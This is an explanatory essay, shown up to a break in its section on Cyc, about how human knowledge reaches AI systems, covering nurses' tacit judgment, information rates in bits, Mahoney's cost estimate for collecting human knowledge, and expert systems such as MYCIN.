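# How human knowledge gets into AI systems, and what limits the transfer

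## What it means to move knowledge from people to machines

Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do comes from what people already knew. Programmers write rules for them by hand. Companies train them on text from books and the web, on recordings of people driving or handling objects, and on answers and ratings from paid workers. A few laboratories read signals from living brains, and some researchers hope eventually to scan a brain's structure in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Each of these is a channel, a route by which something a person knows becomes something a machine can use. Channels differ in how much knowledge they carry and how much they lose. On one view of AI's future, their limited capacity, more than any shortage of computing power, will determine how soon machines match people in every area.

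### A nurse's worry

A nurse may think a patient is getting worse even though his pulse, blood pressure and temperature are within their limits, because he is greyer than yesterday, keeps shifting about in bed, and has something odd about his eyes. Some hospitals let nurses call an emergency team on the basis of this kind of worry alone. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what triggers it and condensed 170 descriptions into 37 signs in ten groups. Several of the groups, such as changes in breathing or new pain, could be recorded on a form. Another was "knowing without a rationale", where nurses described a gut feeling or could not say what was wrong. A hospital would want to capture this worry because it sometimes came before any change in the vital signs.

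For a machine to use what this nurse knows, the knowledge must pass through four steps: she holds it in her head, she expresses it or shows it in what she does, someone or something records it, and a machine takes it up. Some of it can be lost at each step.

Knowledge that stays in a clinician's head is available only where she is. The ward loses it when her shift ends, and the hospital loses it when she retires. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) says that one of the basic constraints on human minds is that people cannot transfer the contents of one brain directly to another, and that language and teaching only partly get around this.

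Nurses struggle to articulate or justify a concern that rests on subtle signs when vital signs have not changed, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026). A nurse may say "He doesn't look right", which passes on her conclusion but almost none of what led to it, or she may decide that she has too little evidence to bother a doctor. Her behaviour can still reveal her concern, because a worried nurse checks on the patient more often.

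More knowledge is lost when nurses record what they know. In the review by Douw and colleagues, 11 of the 13 qualitative studies mentioned knowing without a rationale, while none of the five studies that analysed nurses' worry calls did. The call forms may have had no place for a hunch, nurses with only a hunch may not have called, or they may have found a measurable sign to report instead. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Nurses also type their concerns into the comments in electronic records, but colleagues rarely read them, and *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that the screen has no good equivalent of circling a worrying value in red on a paper chart.

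In the last step, a machine takes up the knowledge. A group led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University built a program, the CONCERN Early Warning System, that works from patterns in a nurse's charting rather than asking for her opinion. Rossetti (2024) gives two examples in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*: a nurse takes vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires them every six, or she withholds a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is around 60 when it is usually about 90. Every hour, the program processes the past 24 hours of records and puts a green, yellow or red mark on the patient list, where the whole team can see it.

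Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues developed the model on 217,166 hospital stays and then ran a year-long trial in 74 hospital units, half of which displayed the mark (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). Over 60,893 stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower where staff could see the mark. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the mark and 0.95% without it. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, which would fit with staff acting sooner. This is strong evidence that something useful was transferred, but we can't tell how much, because the trial tested the whole package, including the staff training and the effect of doctors and nurses looking at the same mark.

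Wan and colleagues come closer to measuring the amount. They used intensive-care records to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest, and graded the predictions with the F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. A standard score based on vital signs reached 0.16. A model given only how often staff had charted each kind of observation reached 0.19, and a model given both reached 0.25, so the charting held information that the vital signs lacked. But the combined model caught only 28% of the cases, and about three in four of its alarms were false. A count of blood-pressure readings shows that the nurse went back to look, but not what she saw. The counts were also crude, with no time of day, for example, so a better model might recover more from the same records. However, some very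 sick patients presumably get extra checks because a doctor ordered them, and in those cases the count doesn't reflect a nurse's hunch.

The trial's good result can hide a further limit, which is that CONCERN receives a nurse's judgment about one patient at a time but does not acquire her skill. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Moving the skill itself, so that a machine could assess a patient and identify cause for concern without a nurse, is a much larger job.

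### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what a person can state in words or symbols, such as the dose of a drug or the heart rate at which ward policy requires a call. Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully state. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) traces his best-known statement, "we can know more than we can tell", to the opening pages of his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

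In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that a person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. He explains that skilled people attend to a whole and rely on its parts. The rider attends to the road and relies on hundreds of small muscular adjustments. He can describe the road but can't say much about the adjustments, and if he switches his attention to them he rides worse, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Polanyi thinks we recognise a face or a disease in the same way, relying on faint visual clues instead of muscle movements. He also cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but when questioned they picked out the wrong syllables.

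Polanyi thought the line between tacit and explicit knowledge could shift. Motion studies, for example, can make part of a skill explicit by identifying some of its movements. Experts also leave out some knowledge that is not tacit in his sense. Surgeons describing an operation omit many steps but recall some of them when prompted. But Polanyi held that any analysis of a skill is incomplete, because a pupil who has learned the parts must still learn to put them together. A teacher can only point to examples and leave the pupil to work out the rest, which is why medical students learn diagnosis at the bedside as well as from textbooks.

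Polanyi's argument shows that a machine will miss the tacit part of human knowledge if it can learn only from what people state. The tacit part can still be learned from examples and practice, as the medical student learns it. Whether a machine can do the same depends on whether anyone can record enough examples, and on whether the machine is good at inferring what the examples leave unstated.

### Counting in bits

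The bit is a common unit for comparing channels as different as typing and brain implants. It is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If the nurse answers yes or no to "is he getting worse?", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, she has conveyed one bit. More generally, a message that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an answer everyone expected carries little information.

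Most patients on a real ward are doing fine, so the coloured mark carries less information on average than the 1.58 bits (log₂3) it would carry if green, yellow and red were equally likely. If 90% of marks are green, 8% yellow and 2% red, a red mark carries 5.6 bits and a green one 0.15, and the average is 0.54 bits. Throughput is the number of useful bits a channel carries per second. One mark an hour at 0.54 bits is about 0.00015 bits per second. The true figure is lower because each mark is usually the same as the previous one.

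Bits measure the quantity of information, not its value. A photograph of the patient's lunch takes up millions of bits, while the red mark that might save his life takes up fewer than six. A large number of bits also doesn't mean that the right knowledge was transferred. Polanyi describes how British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features. If we assume the file offered 110 options for each of five features, a witness's choices would carry about 34 bits, enough in principle to give everyone on Earth a different face. Yet the police used the composite as only one clue among others, and a witness who cannot identify a man from a photograph may still pick him out of a line-up.

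### How a machine takes knowledge up

CONCERN uses decision trees, which sort patients through branching series of simple tests, but today's arguments about AI centre on neural networks. A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and passes them through many layers to produce an output. The adjustable numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and large networks have billions of them. They start out random. In training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network's knowledge is stored in the resulting values. A single fact is usually spread over many parameters, and each parameter plays a part in many facts, so nobody can simply look up what a network has learned or type in a correction. But the parameters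 are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. Given "the patient was pale and", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token the writer used. If the model had given that token a one in four chance, the token carried two bits of information that the model had failed to predict, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. Nobody has to mark which sentences contain knowledge. Griffiths estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on as many words as a person would say in over 5,000 years of nonstop talking, and training sets have since grown many times larger.

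Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might collect a few thousand patient descriptions, each with an experienced nurse's assessment, and train the model to produce similar assessments. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but people pick or write the examples for the task, which makes each one more relevant and much more expensive.

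Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of model answers. The system attempts a task, and the training program strengthens or weakens whatever produced the attempt, depending on its score. A person can supply the score by saying which of two answers is better, which conveys at most one bit of information. A program can supply it when the result can be checked automatically, as with a game of chess or software that must pass tests. In that case, people contribute the rules and the checker, and the system may discover things that no person told it.

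### Four questions and a claim about general AI

Any channel can be judged by how much of what people know it can reach, how fast it runs, what it loses, and what resources it uses. The nurse's charting captures only knowledge that changes what she charts. It transfers that knowledge very slowly and, going by Wan and colleagues, loses much of it, but it takes hardly any of her time because she has to keep the chart anyway. Interviewing her would reach her reasons, or the ones she can state, but would take her off the ward. Nearly every channel involves trade-offs of this kind.

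They also bear on general AI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. The claim is that such a system needs a large share of what people know, and that getting that knowledge out of people is slow and expensive. Knowledge transfer would therefore be the binding constraint on general AI, which means that progress depends mainly on how fast it happens and that adding more of the other inputs helps little. If that is right, forecasts based on the growth of computing power will tend to predict general AI too early, because computing power can grow much faster than people can pass on what they know by talking, writing or demonstrating.

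People have long worried that human knowledge is hard to get into machines. Builders of expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and the computer scientist Matt Mahoney has argued that collecting human knowledge is the main cost of general AI. In *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, a self-published essay, Paquette (2020) doubted that people could give a machine the equivalent of a high school diploma in less than a year. He assumed that a system cannot gain knowledge simply by crawling through data, which is hard to maintain now that language models have learned so much from text.

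A more general difficulty for the claim is that, as Griffiths notes, what one machine has learned can be copied directly to another, whereas every new nurse must start from the beginning. A slow and costly transfer from people to machines might then be tolerable, because it has to succeed only once for each piece of knowledge. The total burden depends on how much knowledge there is to move and how much of it a machine could work out without us.

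## How much people know, how fast they can express it, and what collecting it would cost

Mahoney's argument starts from how much one person knows, a figure he takes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer estimated that an adult remembers around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, about as much as two hours of compressed music. He reached this estimate in several ways, using the rate at which people add to long-term memory, the rate at which they forget, and how much they must have stored to do tasks that depend on memory.

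### Landauer's billion bits

The learning rates came from experiments, some of them Landauer's own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle describes the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested what people remembered, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, because someone with only a vague memory can still pick the right answer. They often asked the same questions of people who had not seen or heard the material, and counted only the difference between the groups' scores as memory.

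Suppose people who have not read a passage get half of a set of true/false questions about it right, as they would by guessing. Readers who get every question right have shown one bit of memory per question, while those who get 75% right have shown only about 0.19 bits per question, because most of the uncertainty remains. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time people had to study the material and found nearly the same rate, about two bits per second, for words, pictures and music.

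Picture recognition is harder to convert into bits. The psychologist Lionel Standing and two colleagues showed people 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each. The viewers then saw pairs of one old and one new photograph, and picked the old one about 90% of the time. One way to estimate the bits is to assume that memory stores a short code for each photograph, and that a picture seems familiar if its code matches any stored code. With 2,560 codes stored, new pictures will often match by accident unless the codes are long. Under this assumption, a score of 90% means that about one new picture in five matches by accident, leaving the viewer to guess, which implies codes of 13 or 14 bits. Spread over 5 or 10 seconds of viewing, this is between 1.3 and 2.7 bits per second, in line with Landauer's rate. But a more economical way of storing the codes would need fewer bits, so the estimate depends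 on the model of memory as well as on the test score.

Two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day comes to 42 million bits a year, or 2.9 billion over 70 years. Forgetting lowers the total. If a person forgot 5% of what she knew each year, her knowledge would level off when losses equalled gains, at 42 million divided by 0.05, or 840 million bits. If she forgot 2% a year, it would reach about 1.6 billion bits by age 70. These rates are only illustrative, but the total stays within about a factor of two of a billion bits over a fair range of assumptions.

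The other method infers how much people know from what they can do. Suppose someone knows 100,000 words, faces, places and other items, and her knowledge consists of links between them. Picking out one item from 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a billion bits could encode about 60 million links, or 600 for each item. It's hard to say whether 600 is right, but 6 looks far too few and 60,000 far too many.

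Merkle thought Landauer's estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also isn't quite a measure of what a machine would need, because it includes useless memories and, as Merkle points out, leaves out what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle.

### Why synapse counts give a much larger number

Most neuroscientists think that memories are stored largely in the strengths of synapses, the contacts where neurons pass signals to one another. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by an estimated 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 50 terabytes. That is half a million times Landauer's figure. Other counts of synapses run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, according to Merkle, and AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) gives a range of 10 to 100 terabytes. The mathematician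 John von Neumann had earlier arrived at 10²⁰ bits by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime, which measures signals sent rather than information stored.

The number of synapses sets an upper limit on what a brain could hold. A brain could reach that limit only if every combination of synapse strengths worked and each amounted to different knowledge. In *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, a post to a mailing list, Mahoney (2009) suggested three reasons why real brains might hold much less. Brains may keep spare copies in case of damage. They need many neurons to produce a smooth result from on-off signals, since a muscle fibre can only be on or off and a steady movement takes thousands of them. And the visual system has to repeat the same circuits across the whole field of view, whereas a computer could slide one small filter over the image. Mahoney said he couldn't explain all of the discrepancy.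 Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have so much more capacity than they need for storage.

Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain keeps spare copies of its circuits. A small stroke in the visual cortex can wipe out sight in one part of the visual field, which shouldn't happen if a duplicate circuit could take over. But they accept that the brain may learn wastefully, using many more synapses than the content requires.

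They also get a tighter limit by considering how information could enter the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, so inheritance can supply at most 0.8 gigabytes. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would add just under 4 gigabytes. The total is below 5 gigabytes, about ten thousand times smaller than the figure from synapses and 40 times larger than Landauer's. Much of the gap with Landauer's estimate comes from their deliberately generous assumptions that a person learns at a memory champion's speed and never sleeps or forgets.

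This limit holds only if experience has no faster route into the brain, and perceptual learning is the obvious candidate for one. A child sees millions of images, and some of their common features may shape her visual system without her noticing. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself, but even perfect adaptation would have taught it only that edges fall within a 40-degree range instead of a 180-degree one. That is log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The same two bits can adjust circuits all over the visual field.

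The kitten argument seems right for the general statistics of scenes, such as the mix of angles or colours, but it is less convincing for trained perception. A nurse who can tell a dangerous pallor from ordinary tiredness has learned something more specific than a mix of colours. Landauer's picture tests wouldn't detect that skill, because they measure whether someone remembers a particular photograph. Motor skill raises the same problem. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly proposed how experience could bypass the 10-bit limit, but the lack of a proposal is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. A billion bits is therefore a reasonable estimate of what people can recall or recognise, but it may be well short of everything they have learned.

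### Typing, talking and ten bits per second

However much people know, they can express it only slowly. A letter of English carries about one bit of information on average. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated this average in 1951 by having people guess a text one letter at a time. Each character would carry 4.75 bits (log₂27) if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, but readers can predict most letters from the ones before.

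Zheng and Meister use Shannon's figure to calculate how much information a good typist conveys when she copies a manuscript. She types 120 words a minute, which is two words a second. At five characters a word and one bit a character, this comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

They don't count how hard a typist hits the keys or when she blinks, because neither changes the text. They also note that expert typists slow down drastically when copying random letters, which suggests that typists rely on the predictability of English.

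Few people type at 120 words a minute. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51, which would be about 4 bits per second. They were copying text, and someone who must first work out what she knows and then find words for it will usually be slower.

Speech is faster, but how much faster depends on how the information is measured. At 160 words a minute, a recommended pace for narrating lessons, Zheng and Meister's method gives 13 bits per second. Their survey of other people's measurements includes a figure of 39 bits per second, from a 2019 study of speech in 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain holds speech sounds in readiness, explains that speakers produce around six syllables a second, and that languages with faster syllables carry less information in each one. The rate is therefore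 35 to 40 bits per second in nearly every language, or between six and seven bits a syllable.

According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), Coupé's 39 bits per second measures the information rate of speech at the level of sounds, while Bergey and DeDeo estimate about 13 at the level of words. A listener who knows what the conversation is about can predict much of what is coming, and a count based on sounds accounts for little of that predictability. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, treats 20 bits per second as roughly the most a person can convey to an agent by talking.

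The same hour of talk contains fewer bits for a listener or language model that can already predict much of it. A rate of 13 bits per second is therefore better than 39 for estimating how fast people could pass on what they know, and even 13 is probably too high for an hour of rambling.

Zheng and Meister think the limit has little to do with how fast people can move their fingers or tongues. In 2023 the speedcuber Tommy Cherry inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while hardly using his muscles. A memory champion memorised the order of a pack of cards, which contains 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record holder for memorising strings of ones and zeros memorised 1,467 digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Professional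 players of the video game StarCraft reach 10 bits per second.

Some entries in Zheng and Meister's survey are well above ten bits per second, such as reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. A factor of four makes little difference to their question of why people act on so little information when each eye can take in more than a billion bits per second, but it matters to anyone paying people by the hour.

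Other scientists have mostly accepted the figure for deliberate thought. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes the limit as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". But Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher rate. Paradromics, a brain-implant company, estimates that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, updated 10 times a second.

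That sum probably overstates the information in posture, for the same reason that 4.75 bits overstates the information in a letter. A knee is usually very near where it was a tenth of a second ago, and the joints move together. Sauerbrei's point still stands, and it matters for machines. People stay upright without putting the skill into words, so a rate measured on typists can't be used to estimate how fast a camera or a motion sensor could record it.

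Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits per second counts only choices that alter the outcome of a task, and that a few such choices can have large effects. A short sentence can convey a rich meaning because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, which the sentence only has to update. When one nurse tells another "same as bed four last night", she passes on perhaps 30 bits, but her colleague understands a whole clinical picture. A machine would need the same context to learn much from those 30 bits, so the cost of collecting knowledge depends partly on how much the machine already knows.

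### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

Mahoney works on data compression, a field that routinely measures text in bits. In *The future of AGI*, a February 2019 message to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) mailing list, he divided the problem into hardware, software and knowledge. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had made only the hardware cheaper. Programmers still wrote about 10 lines of code a day, as they had in 1950, and people could communicate at only about 150 words a minute. He put the potential reward at $87 trillion a year, the amount the world paid people for work that machines couldn't do.

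In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls that he put the cost of automating human labour at $1 quadrillion (10¹⁵ dollars) in 2013. Most of it was for collecting a billion bits from each person as fast as people can speak or type. He doesn't set out the sum in that essay. What follows is a reconstruction, which uses the numbers in his posts where he gives them and plausible ones where he doesn't:

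- 150 words a minute × 6 characters a word (counting the space) × 1 bit a character = 900 bits a minute, or 15 bits per second.
- 1 billion bits ÷ 15 bits per second = 67 million seconds, or about 18,500 hours.
- 18,500 hours × 8 billion people × $7 an hour = about $1.04 quadrillion.

Everyone on Earth would have to talk full-time for about nine years. The $7 hourly wage is an assumption, but it is of the right order, since $87 trillion shared among 8 billion people comes to between $5 and $6 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At $7, one person's knowledge would cost $130,000 to collect. AI Impacts, using disk prices of about $30 a terabyte, estimated that storing everything in a human brain would cost between $300 and $3,000, even with the very large capacity estimates based on synapses. Mahoney's central point is that collecting a person's knowledge costs far more than storing it.

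A quadrillion dollars is about eleven and a half years of the $87 trillion, so it might be a good investment if it bought machines that could do all that work.

Some of Mahoney's own figures differ from those in the reconstruction. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, summarised an essay by Mahoney on the cost of AI in *Issue 28* (2017). The summary gives the rate of knowledge collection as 7 bits per person per second, not 15. At that rate, each person would need about 40,000 hours, and the bill would double at the same wage. Clark also lists the hardware needed to replace all human labour as 10²⁶ operations per second and 10²⁵ bits of memory. Divided among ten billion people, the memory comes to 10¹⁵ bits each, the same as the number of synapses Mahoney gave for one brain in 2009, so he seems to have been pricing a machine with room for a separate copy of everyone.

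The reconstructed cost also depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to express what they know. It falls to about $400 trillion at 39 bits per second and rises to about $3 quadrillion at the average typist's 51 words a minute.

Landauer's tests also gave credit for things people could recognise but might never have thought to mention. Nobody can recite a billion bits unprompted, so an interviewer would have to prompt for much of it, which takes more time. But these corrections change the answer by a factor of ten at most, unless people can't express a large part of what they know even when prompted. The number of people whose knowledge the machine needs can change it by a factor of millions.

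### How much of it is the same in everyone

Another member of the mailing list had already asked Mahoney in 2009 whether a machine might copy a brain's behaviour with much less information than the brain can store. Mahoney replied that by a billion bits he meant the brain's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce what it does. An observer could then tell apart 2 to the power of a billion possible brains by their behaviour, and picking out one of them takes a billion bits. But he supposed that "you could get by with less" if the goal was to produce just *a* brain, one that could pass for human in conversation.

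He didn't say how much less. If it takes N bits to specify one particular brain, and any of M different brains would do, then N − log₂M bits are enough. A machine that has to do a bookkeeper's job, for example, needs to know about accounts, but it doesn't need any bookkeeper's childhood memories, and it can have any reasonable set of habits.

If 99% of what each person knows is also known to others, one person can supply that shared part for everyone, at a one-time cost of $130,000. The remaining 1%, which is unique to each person, is 10 million bits and takes 185 hours to dictate. Collecting it from everyone in the world would cost about $10 trillion, or about six weeks of the $87 trillion a year.

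Now suppose that one expert in each of 1,000 occupations is enough, and that each expert dictates the full billion bits. This would take 18.5 million hours in total. Experts charge more than $7 an hour, but even at $100 an hour the dictation would cost less than $2 billion.

| Whose knowledge | Hours of talking | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from 8 billion people | 150 trillion | $1 quadrillion at $7 an hour |
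| 1% from each of 8 billion people, and the shared 99% once | 1.5 trillion | $10 trillion at $7 an hour |
| Everything from one expert in each of 1,000 occupations | 18.5 million | $1.9 billion at $100 an hour |

Both the 1% and the 1,000 occupations are round numbers chosen for the calculation. The 1% comes to 10 million bits, which is about 1.7 million words, or 17 long books. Most people could probably fill 17 books with details of their own lives and families, but it is less plausible that the average worker has that much knowledge that her job requires and no colleague shares.

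The case of one expert per occupation, by contrast, underestimates the cost. Experts in the same job disagree, and some of what they need is local, such as which supplier delivers late, how a particular boiler behaves in cold weather, or what a certain patient looks like on a good day. That knowledge also goes out of date, so someone has to keep collecting it. Even nine years of dictation wouldn't capture a tacit skill. The true cost of collecting what people can state is probably between the bottom two rows of the table. That range is very wide, but Mahoney's quadrillion is well above it.

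Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project to build a general AI, objected to the same kind of multiplication in his reply to the 2019 message. Mahoney had argued that a machine could not start improving itself until it matched the intelligence of human civilisation, which he put at 7 billion times that of one person. Goertzel replied that this was obviously an upper bound and that a system designed for the purpose might need far less.

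### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel objected mainly to the limit of 150 words a minute, which he said "obviously makes no sense". Face recognition programs had learned much faster than that by taking in large numbers of photographs at once. Once programs could handle language well enough, they would gain a lot of knowledge by reading the web, without anyone having to type it in.

He was right about the web. The language models of the following years learned from more text than any group of interviewers could have collected. People still wrote that text at a few bits per second each, but they did so over decades and for their own reasons, so the AI companies did not have to pay for most of those hours. If a fact is already in a document that a company can get hold of, collecting it adds almost nothing to the cost Mahoney estimated. The remaining cost is for knowledge that nobody has written down.

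Photographs get around the limit in a different way. A camera records a face in a fraction of a second without anyone having to describe it, and a program can work out from many such pictures how faces differ. People can't put some of this perceptual knowledge into words, but the program can learn it from the pictures. Photographs help less when the knowledge is a judgment about the picture. A program could learn what patients look like from a million photographs, but somebody would still have to tell it which patients worried an experienced nurse, or what happened to them afterwards. Hospitals may have the outcomes on file, but they are much less likely to have a record of the nurse's concerns.

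Mahoney still made this argument in 2025, writing that the high cost of collecting knowledge may now be obvious because AI had been available for three years and had "yet to put a dent in the job market". His claim about jobs is disputable, and even if it is true, it is weak evidence for his explanation. Firms can be slow to change how they work, and a model that knows everything a job requires may still make too many mistakes on long tasks to do them unsupervised. Supporting Mahoney's view would require showing that models fail at these jobs mainly because they lack knowledge that the workers have.

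## Writing knowledge in by hand

The most direct way to give a machine knowledge is to write it down in a form the machine can use. Alan Turing estimated how long this might take in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He guessed that a machine would need at most about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, so he thought sixty people working at his rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

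Turing's arithmetic is about right, since 1,000 × 60 × 50 × 365 is 1.1 billion digits. The total happens to match Landauer's later estimate that an adult's memory holds a billion bits, though Turing was only guessing.

Turing wanted a faster method than 3,000 years of labour. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then teaching it. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as educating a human child. He wasn't sure how much to build in at the start, but one option was a complete system of logical inference, with most of the storage used for definitions and propositions. Over the next few decades, much of AI research tried a version of this in which people wrote the propositions by hand.

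### Building an expert system

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls DENDRAL the first expert system. A group at Stanford University developed it in the 1960s and 1970s for one narrow job, working out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, another Stanford program, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics.

MYCIN's builders kept the medical knowledge separate from the code that applied it, so that they could change a rule without rewriting the program. They interviewed doctors to settle on a vocabulary of organisms, tests and sites of infection, and wrote rules for the common cases. Then they ran the program on more cases, asked an expert to pick out the wrong answers, and repaired the rules. Here is a simplified rule in MYCIN's style:

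> IF the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows only without oxygen,
> THEN it is *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.6).

Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a purple dye in a standard laboratory test. The 0.6 is the expert's rating of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, where 1 is certainty.

Suppose a patient falls ill after bowel surgery and his blood contains a gram-negative rod. The laboratory doesn't yet know whether it can grow in oxygen. The program suggests *E. coli* and leaves out *Bacteroides*, which the expert thinks is a mistake because *Bacteroides* lives in the gut. She asks the program why it left it out. It lists the rules that could have reached that conclusion, which in this case is only the rule above, and shows that it failed on the missing oxygen result. There is nothing wrong with that rule, so she adds another:

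> IF the organism is a gram-negative rod, and it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut,
> THEN it is *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.7).

She runs the case again and *Bacteroides* appears on the list. This case is invented, but *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) describes a similar repair using TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct rules. In that paper's example, the expert notices an error in the identities the system has deduced, uses the program's explanations to find the cause, and supplies a new rule.

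The repair has side effects. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a). Once the oxygen result arrives and both rules apply, the certainty of *Bacteroides* is 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. The expert wrote her rule for a case with a missing result, but it also raises the certainty when nothing is missing. If an older rule already counted recent bowel surgery as evidence for *Bacteroides*, and the surgery is also the reason for thinking the organism came from the gut, the program counts the surgery twice, which she can't see by reading her own rule.

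### Why knowledge acquisition was the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, one of the leaders of the DENDRAL project, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building expert systems. The programs were only as good as the expertise in them, which had to be drawn from experts one rule at a time. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), he said his group had wanted "a gold bar" from a doctor, meaning all the doctor's rules of good judgment packaged together. He contrasted this with machine learning today, which he said works from gold dust and needs 100,000 grains of it.

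Feigenbaum recalled getting 400 rules for a program on lung disease from about 215 cases. His colleague Peter Friedland added that the cases came with the doctor's explanation of each diagnosis, and that the diagnoses alone wouldn't have been enough. Picking one diagnosis out of 16 equally likely ones takes four bits, so 215 diagnoses would carry at most 860 bits, or about two bits for each of the 400 rules. Most of what went into the rules must have come from the explanations.

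Some experts can't explain how they do their work. Denny Brown, another participant, described people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and don't know what they are looking for, so an interviewer would get no rules out of them. They train a newcomer by having him guess and telling him whether he was right. Other experts can state what they do but leave parts of it out, like the surgeons who skipped steps when describing an operation. Testing the program on cases helped with these omissions, because a wrong answer often reminded the expert of what she had left out.

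Interactions between rules were a separate problem that would remain even with an expert who could explain their knowledge perfectly. A set of 400 rules contains 79,800 pairs, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In most pairs the two rules don't interact, but somebody has to know which pairs do.

Rules also get harder to maintain as they multiply, particularly when nobody has recorded the reasons for them. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, but the rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A programmer who knew only the rule couldn't tell whether to make an exception for a child whose life was in danger. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, argues that its rules were condensed from underlying models of disease, and that writing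 out the missing structure, strategy and justification would make such a system easier to understand and change. However, the experts would have to supply even more knowledge.

Early on, researchers looked for a way to avoid the interviews. King notes that Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL, learned its rules from examples. But Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems in the oil industry, said at the 2018 meeting that he had never seen a project with enough labelled examples for the kind of learning that works today.

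### Cyc, the largest attempt

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to give machines the common sense that expert systems lacked. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that a program with a broad base of general knowledge could fall back on it in unexpected situations. They also argued that such a program would be easier to add to, because a new piece of knowledge would usually resemble an existing one, which a person could copy and edit.

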